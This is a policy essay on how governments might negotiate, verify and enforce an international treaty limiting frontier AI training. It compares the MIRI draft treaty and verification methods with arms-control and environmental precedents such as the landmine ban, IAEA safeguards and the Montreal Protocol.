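The conference agreed to two more years of work but not to negotiate a binding treaty. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty is still possible. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of such a treaty.

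A treaty on frontier AI needs American and Chinese consent anyway, so giving those two states vetoes adds no obstacle. The problem with a consensus forum is that every other member has a veto too. A state that hoped to host data centres, or that wanted a concession on something unrelated, could hold up a deal that both leading powers had accepted.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021, more than twenty heads of government and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for a pandemic treaty. WHO's members can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but they spent about three years seeking consensus and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The United States began leaving WHO in January 2025 and dropped out of the talks. In May 2025, the remaining members approved a text in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it the next day.

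The negotiators had left the hardest part for later. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and drugs in return for samples of dangerous germs found on their territory, and richer countries with large drug companies resisted. Under the text, manufacturers that take part would make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. An annex is supposed to settle how this works, and states can't sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. Negotiators were meant to finish it by May 2026. Once the agreement is open for signature, 60 states must ratify it before it takes effect. In December 2026, more than five years after the leaders' appeal, it was still not in force.

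Even then, it would bind governments to little. It expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations and leaves each state in charge of its own health policy.

A worldwide AI forum would probably have the same argument, but over access to AI instead of vaccines. Dwan helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN declaration, and told Goldberg that some developing countries suspected "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. She thinks agreement on the risks has grown since. Still, governments with no frontier developers to restrain will reasonably ask what they get for signing, and agreeing on an answer may take years.

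### The landmine treaty

The campaign against landmines moved much faster because it left the consensus forum. In May 1996 the members of the conventional weapons convention agreed to only mild restrictions on mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them back the following year to sign a complete ban. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in under three weeks in September 1997. In December 122 states signed it, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than two and a half years after the invitation.

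The negotiations moved quickly partly because the participants could refuse a superpower. The rules in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. When the United States asked for a delay and an exception for Korea, the other states said no, and the United States didn't sign. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out.

The treaty still had some effect on outsiders. The legal trade in mines almost stopped, and American forces have hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

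Then Russia, which never joined the mine ban treaty, laid mines across Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine, also a party, announced that it was suspending the treaty, although its text doesn't provide for suspension. Most parties have stayed in, so the ban hasn't collapsed, but the five states that left all border Russia.

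The mine ban treaty is an awkward precedent for a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China. Shame was more effective against mines because armies could manage without them fairly easily, and neither power thinks it could easily do without frontier AI. Willing states do have one advantage over the mine campaigners, because they control part of the supply. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to license exports of the lithography machines that advanced chipmakers need. But no Dutch government has shown the nerve to use that power against Washington.

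### Starting with the leading powers

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban, then opened it to all states, and about a hundred others signed within months. France and China refused, and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar course. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they hadn't agreed on it. Other states won changes, including a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, but France and China didn't join until 1992.

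This route suits AI best because it begins with the two states whose restraint matters most and lets them settle their disagreements before other states add theirs. Its main weakness is that some states may stay out. France and China didn't wreck the test ban by refusing to join, since a few more atmospheric tests did limited harm, but a third country that trained a superintelligence while the first two held back could defeat the agreement's purpose. Washington and Beijing would therefore need the main chip suppliers and data-centre hosts to join within months, and would have to offer them something in return. Many states without nuclear weapons still complain that the nuclear powers never kept their side of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

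As of December 2026, the small-group route consists of the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September. Most multilateral activity on AI has taken place outside this route.

### What governments have signed on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the first binding treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states.

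Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests a reason for the delay. A government improves its reputation as soon as it signs, but ratifying may require new domestic laws. Once the convention took effect, the parties would also start meeting to interpret it and monitor how each carries it out.

Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about superintelligence. It largely exempts research on unreleased systems, excludes national defence, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. China, India and Russia could not take part in the negotiations, and GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

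The United Nations has chosen near-universal membership with almost no obligations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises research and may not prescribe policy. Governments can use the Dialogue to compare approaches, but it cannot make rules. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

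The UN panel could still help governments reach a treaty. Governments set up a similar body for climate change in 1988, which published its first assessment in 1990, and they adopted a climate convention in 1992. A finding about loss of control signed by both Chinese and American scientists would be harder for either government to dismiss as the other's propaganda. But scientific agreement on climate didn't lead to large cuts in emissions, and the AI panel can't inspect AI companies.

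In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published. They want companies to submit models to mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

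That last idea is the closest any group of governments has come to proposing the mechanisms of a regime. The leaders don't say what states should do after convening, and they don't ask for a limit on development. The countries represented include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which had left the landmine treaty months earlier, are also represented.

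France produced its own declaration on 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, including for loss of control, and the developers promised to build in ways to interrupt their systems. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The American Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries are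 not among the six signatories.

Britain hopes to do better through the G20, the group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the compact: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should serve the public good.

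The G20 has an advantage over the other forums because it includes both the United States and China and is small enough for real bargaining. But it has no charter and issues statements, not treaties. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) reports that he and his colleagues found no language of race or rivalry about AI in 71 official G20 documents. He takes this as proof that cooperation can survive rivalry, but it may only show that states can easily sound cooperative in non-binding texts, such as the group's 2019 AI principles.

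Burnham's compact would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, and few people know what form it will take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition might get a text signed in Manchester, but without the United States and China the agreement would be missing major powers, as the landmine treaty is. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, though he has since spoken of joint guardrails with Xi.

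The record of signatures shows how far the two leading powers have gone. The table adds two earlier declarations. In the first, made at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The second, a statement on open and inclusive AI, came from a 2025 summit in Paris. China signed it and the United States and Britain refused, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

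| Text | United States | China | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Outside the talks | Once in force |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | No |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Attended, not a signatory | Not a signatory | No |
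| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Undecided | Undecided | Unclear |

The only text in the table that both have signed is the oldest, and it asked nothing specific of either.

### A shared goal or a narrow mandate

Some supporters of an AI treaty argue that governments can start negotiating without knowing what the rules will be, which is a common objection to such a treaty, as long as they share a clear goal. They can settle the details as they negotiate, as they do in trade talks, where neither side knows at the start what the other will give up. Without a shared goal, governments produce an empty text however long they work on it. On this view, the Pandemic Agreement turned out weak because nobody had decided what it was for. Some states wanted fair access to vaccines, while others wanted better supply chains or attention to animal diseases. Nuclear diplomacy went better and produced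 a series of partial treaties because nearly everyone wanted to avoid a nuclear war. They conclude that AI needs an equally plain goal, such as preventing anyone from building superintelligence until it is known to be safe.

The pandemic example supports this argument well, but the nuclear one is less convincing. In 1946 the Americans and the Soviets both said they wanted to rid the world of atomic bombs, but they had no treaty limiting them until 1963. Similarly, most states discussing autonomous weapons say that humans should stay in control. A goal that every government can endorse without changing its behavior does little to help negotiators, and "human control of AI" is currently such a goal.

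On the other hand, a narrow mandate helps keep out the extra issues that participants want to add to the talks. The delegates in Oslo met to ban one kind of weapon, and anyone who wanted something else did not have to attend. The Montreal Protocol at first covered only eight chemicals, and its parties added dozens more once the system worked. An AI mandate could likewise cover the largest training runs and their inspection, and leave deepfakes, jobs and autonomous weapons to other forums.

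The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie organised in September 2025, takes the broader approach. Its 300 or so prominent signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese researchers, and the Chinese developer Z.ai has endorsed it. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, governments had agreed on none. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line, and its examples range from nuclear command to chatbots that pose as people. Leaving the lines open probably helped the organisers collect signatures from both the United States and China, but it gave governments no specific proposal to accept or refuse.

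A mandate can specify a narrow subject and leave the numerical limits to the negotiations. "Limits on the largest training runs, with inspections" would be enough to start talks between the United States and China. But this mandate offers other countries little, so the two governments would also have to offer chips, access to AI models or money before they could expect others to join.

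## Writing the limits and checking that they are kept

Even under a narrow mandate, negotiators have to set a limit on training that a company can tell it has reached, and give each government a way to find out whether the other is obeying. Researchers have already drafted several texts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed, with fifteen articles and notes on the treaties it borrows from. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe its numbers as best guesses. They republished the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026.

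### What the MIRI draft would ban

Under Article I, no party may develop superintelligence or let anyone on its territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so Article II treats any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company couldn't avoid the ban by disputing whether its model meets the definition, though it might be able to under the Sanders and Casar bill.

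Article IV sets the limits by the number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose to limit the computing used in training, to below the level they thought dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. Their limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from December 2024. People could go on using such models, but nobody could train another with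 that much computing.

Other drafters would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a cap, ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. This thousandfold spread among people with similar fears shows how little anyone knows about where the danger starts.

Article V would give each government 120 days to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a registered facility open to inspection. That deadline looks unrealistic, since the draft's own appendix allows about two years to find the clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

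Article VIII restricts research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the missing chips. It covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over many small sites, and work on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

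The closest American precedent for a ban on publishing ideas about AI is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, and then dropped the case. A ban covering AI would affect far more people. It seems more likely than any other article of the treaty to be removed in negotiation or struck down in court, and without it the limits on chips would become less effective every year.

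The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. A technical body would carry out the inspections, and in an emergency its head could change a threshold for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Under Article X, a challenge inspection (a short-notice search of a suspected site) needs the council's consensus, so either power could block a search of its own territory. The other would still have its satellites and spies, and would judge for itself what a refusal meant.

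MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, says governments are unlikely to adopt all this at once and describes a gradual path. The two powers would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start counting the chips on their own territory. They would then set up secure channels, give each other notice of large training runs, and test inspection methods together before agreeing to anything binding. The incident channel of September 2026 is a small part of this path, but neither government appears to have offered notice of its training runs.

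### Designs that test models instead of banning them

A looser treaty would let developers continue unless a test found something alarming. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter. Under its proposal, a government AI institute would test models above the threshold, and developers would have their security and management audited. The twenty or so governments behind the September 2026 Call for Control also want states to meet when models cross capability thresholds.

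Under this design, companies would have less reason to cheat or to fight ratification, and testers would look directly for dangerous abilities, which the number of operations indicates only roughly. But, as under the MONITOR Act, the test would come only after training, when somebody could already steal the model or use it in secret. Foreign governments would also need to know that the model tested was the one the company was using. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this problem among the main difficulties and add that the science of testing is at an early stage.

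Another weakness of a meeting of states is that nothing happens if they disagree. Disagreement would matter much more if the treaty halted further training until the states agreed to resume it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would combine a fixed cap with a meeting of the parties in Geneva at least once a year to revise it.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

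A cap on operations works only if cheating takes long enough for somebody to notice. The time a cluster needs to reach the cap is

time = cap ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second at peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, meaning that training achieves half that speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster that anyone could legally keep unregistered, would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, so the chip limit fits the training cap quite well.

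An illegal cluster could be much bigger. The table extends the same calculation to larger clusters and to the highest cap in the eight proposals.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |

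With 10,000 hidden chips, a cheater could exceed MIRI's cap in little more than a day. Under the draft, the council must first agree to call for a search, however long that takes, and the government then has 24 hours to admit inspectors.

This is less alarming than it looks, because developers passed 10²⁴ operations years ago and MIRI set its cap low to leave a margin below the danger. Somebody who wanted a superintelligence would probably have to go far beyond the cap. If it took 10²⁷ operations, a cheater with 10,000 chips would need three years, during which a spy or an unhappy employee might expose the project. Inspectors would then mainly need to prevent large hidden clusters from running for months. But the margin depends on a guess about how much computation is dangerous, and it may be too small if that guess is too high.

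### Finding the chips and learning what they do

A regime would have to prevent registered chips from being used to break the rules, track new chips to registered sites, and find unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for unregistered chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

Satellite images reliably reveal sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw some 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Below that size, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, in which a computer program spotted every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would be looking for sites that a government had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed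 cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors could also use sales records to trace chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced. According to Scher and colleagues, smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. American negotiators would surely want those accounted for before signing.

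People may be the best source on a hidden site. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and researchers, and any of them might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They may also work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer can go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prison or worse. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but this helps only those who can leave the country.

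Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must also find out what the chips are doing. One approach is to account for every hour of chip time. The operator declares what each group of chips did and keeps periodic snapshots of any model in training. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the work and check that they get the same results. If the hours they can't account for are too few for an illegal training run, the site passes. Both governments would have to trust the computers used for the reruns, and no shared facility for this exists yet.

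A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering customers' questions, so a slow link can prevent large-scale training and still let a chatbot run. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more doubtful because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, but long-distance training is improving.

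Governments could also check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The servers would cost under $1 million over several years, but the method depends on keeping the chip's key secret.

Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table combines these ratings with the other reviews.

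| Method | What it can check | Readiness | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are at a known site | Usable now | Ansari |
| Satellite images | Whether large undeclared sites exist | Usable now, weak below about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know about | Nearly ready, effect uncertain | Baker and colleagues |
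| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Needs engineering | Ansari |
| Location by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering | Ansari |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips did the declared work | Needs research | Baker and colleagues |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | Ansari |

Built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread as owners replaced their old chips. Add-on devices might come sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that they had seen no significant progress on secure chips. Researchers have since proposed some of the parts. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without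 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, though this would not reveal undeclared chips.

A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on inspectors in buildings. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but it is much more intrusive.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

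The usual model for AI inspection is nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, measure the stocks and leave seals and cameras behind. The agency now has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. A seal only has to make a break obvious afterwards, not prevent it. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI chips.

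Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in practice visited only what states had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency regularly inspected its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without finding a violation. After the Gulf War, inspectors given special powers by the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

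The agency's board responded in 1992 by reaffirming the agency's right to inspect undeclared sites. North Korea soon challenged that right. Samples from the country suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had admitted, and in February 1993 the agency asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1997 the board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare far more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research. Inspectors can visit at a day's notice, or as little as two hours in some cases, and can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. By June 2025 the protocol covered 144 states, but it is optional, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

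An AI treaty that inspected only registered data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where nuclear inspectors checked only declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme. The Additional Protocol, which widened inspectors' access, came six years after that programme was discovered, so an AI treaty needs to include the power to search undeclared sites from the start. AI inspectors would also have less evidence and less time than nuclear inspectors. Uranium traces can stay on a wall for years, but a wiped chip may hold no record of what it did. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within about a month, roughly the time needed to turn it into a weapon. A large hidden cluster could exceed a low cap on training compute in a day, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them.

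### The germ and chemical weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The year after signing the convention, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug organisation that developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet biological weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

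In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. This supports the case for protecting whistleblowers, but it also shows how slow they can be, since Pasechnik defected 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

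The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. They also visit private chemical plants. This is encouraging for AI, because the chemical industry is large and protective of its secrets but still tolerates foreign inspectors.

Inspectors have been less successful with chemical weapons that states hide. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors could never confirm that it had declared everything, and international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

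To look for hidden weapons, any party to the chemical convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection happens only if the council agrees. The convention's rule would be clearly better, provided that Washington and Beijing would sign a treaty that included it. But no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Some may fear that a search that found nothing would clear a cheater, or that the accused state would demand a search in return.

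### When inspection itself is a threat

Two rivals in an arms race could keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limits, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. One side needs to see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it to attack or overtake the other.

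The inspector needs a minimum amount of inspection to be reassured, and the inspected state can safely allow only a certain maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no treaty will satisfy both sides, even if both want one and neither plans to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Those three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

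Iraq's fear was reasonable, because American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on the services that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States had similar fears in 2001, when it rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets.

An inspector in an AI data centre could learn a lot unrelated to compliance, such as how a company trains its models, what the army uses them for, or where an attack would do the most damage. A copied model would be an even bigger loss, because a rival could use it immediately. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that limits are hardest to agree on when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy, a description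 that closely fits AI.

Engineers may be able to reduce the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, describes the ideal as a check that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could come close to this. For instance, a sealed device might confirm, without revealing any code, that a data centre had stayed below the cap. But each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the device, and most such tools don't exist yet.

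A strict treaty that turned off most of the chips able to train frontier models could be easier to check than a mild one that let them run under supervision, though it would cost their owners far more. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off without learning any secrets. Counting chips also reveals fairly little, especially in large data centres that satellites can already see. Counting missiles similarly revealed fairly little about how to defeat them, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. Hundreds of inspections took place in its first few years, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls it perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI.

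### Whether chips are enough like uranium

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that a simple bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1945. By contrast, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, and in just under six it would fit within MIRI's 16-chip limit. The regime would then have to monitor hardware that millions of people own, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable.

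Uranium enrichment became easier too, but safeguards survived because inspectors and spies improved. The first American enrichment plants, in the 1940s, were among the largest buildings in the world. Modern centrifuges can do the work in a much smaller hall, with far less electricity. In 2009 Western governments still exposed an Iranian centrifuge plant inside a mountain before it had enriched any uranium. Enrichment became easier over decades, though, and an AI regime might have only a few years to adapt.

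Chips also wear out, whereas enriched uranium stays usable almost indefinitely. If inspectors controlled new chip production, a secret stockpile would gradually fail, and the cheater couldn't easily replace it. Owners usually replace AI chips within a few years, but many chips would probably still work long after that, so the stockpile could take a long time to fail.

The threefold figure may also overstate the danger from small clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade, and found that these inventions explained only a small part of the estimated gains. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, so small models have improved far more slowly than the threefold figure implies. This helps a regime that stops large runs,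 unless somebody invents a method that works well at small scale.

Everything else in the draft depends on the research ban. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and a sufficiently good one, running on chips that inspectors had approved, could help find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of this. Models have improved a great deal since then, and checking what a model is being used for is harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. The longer governments wait, the more a treaty would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

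Even a partly effective ban would cause a long delay. If it cut the annual improvement from threefold to 1.4-fold, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 19 years, instead of six, to come within reach of an unregistered cluster.

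## Paying for the regime and making violations costly

An AI treaty needs money to pay inspectors and penalties that leave a government caught cheating worse off than if it had complied. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, usually called the most successful environmental treaty, dealt with both problems.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, but the first evidence of a large loss came from Antarctica. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in Montreal in September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused this loss. While delegates were meeting there, NASA was flying an aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Its instruments measured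 the least ozone where they measured the most chlorine monoxide, which forms when CFCs break down. NASA announced this result two weeks after the signing.

Industry dropped its opposition in stages. American producers accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, but DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, planned to keep selling them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over North America and Europe too, and on 24 March DuPont promised to phase CFCs out. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was already developing substitutes.

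The original terms of the Montreal Protocol were modest. Rich countries would freeze their use of five CFCs and three related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and halve their CFC use by 1999. But the parties could speed up these cuts by a vote that bound all of them, without a new round of ratifications. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

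Other provisions gave reluctant states a reason to join. Parties could not buy the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either. They extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, and more of them each time another country joined. Barrett's simple model leaves out this kind of penalty. South Korea, a big exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992.

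Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. India and China still refused to join without money, so in 1990 the parties set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid in more than $4 billion.

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have eliminated about 98% of ozone-destroying chemicals. Scientists assessing the ozone layer for the UN in 2022 expected it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

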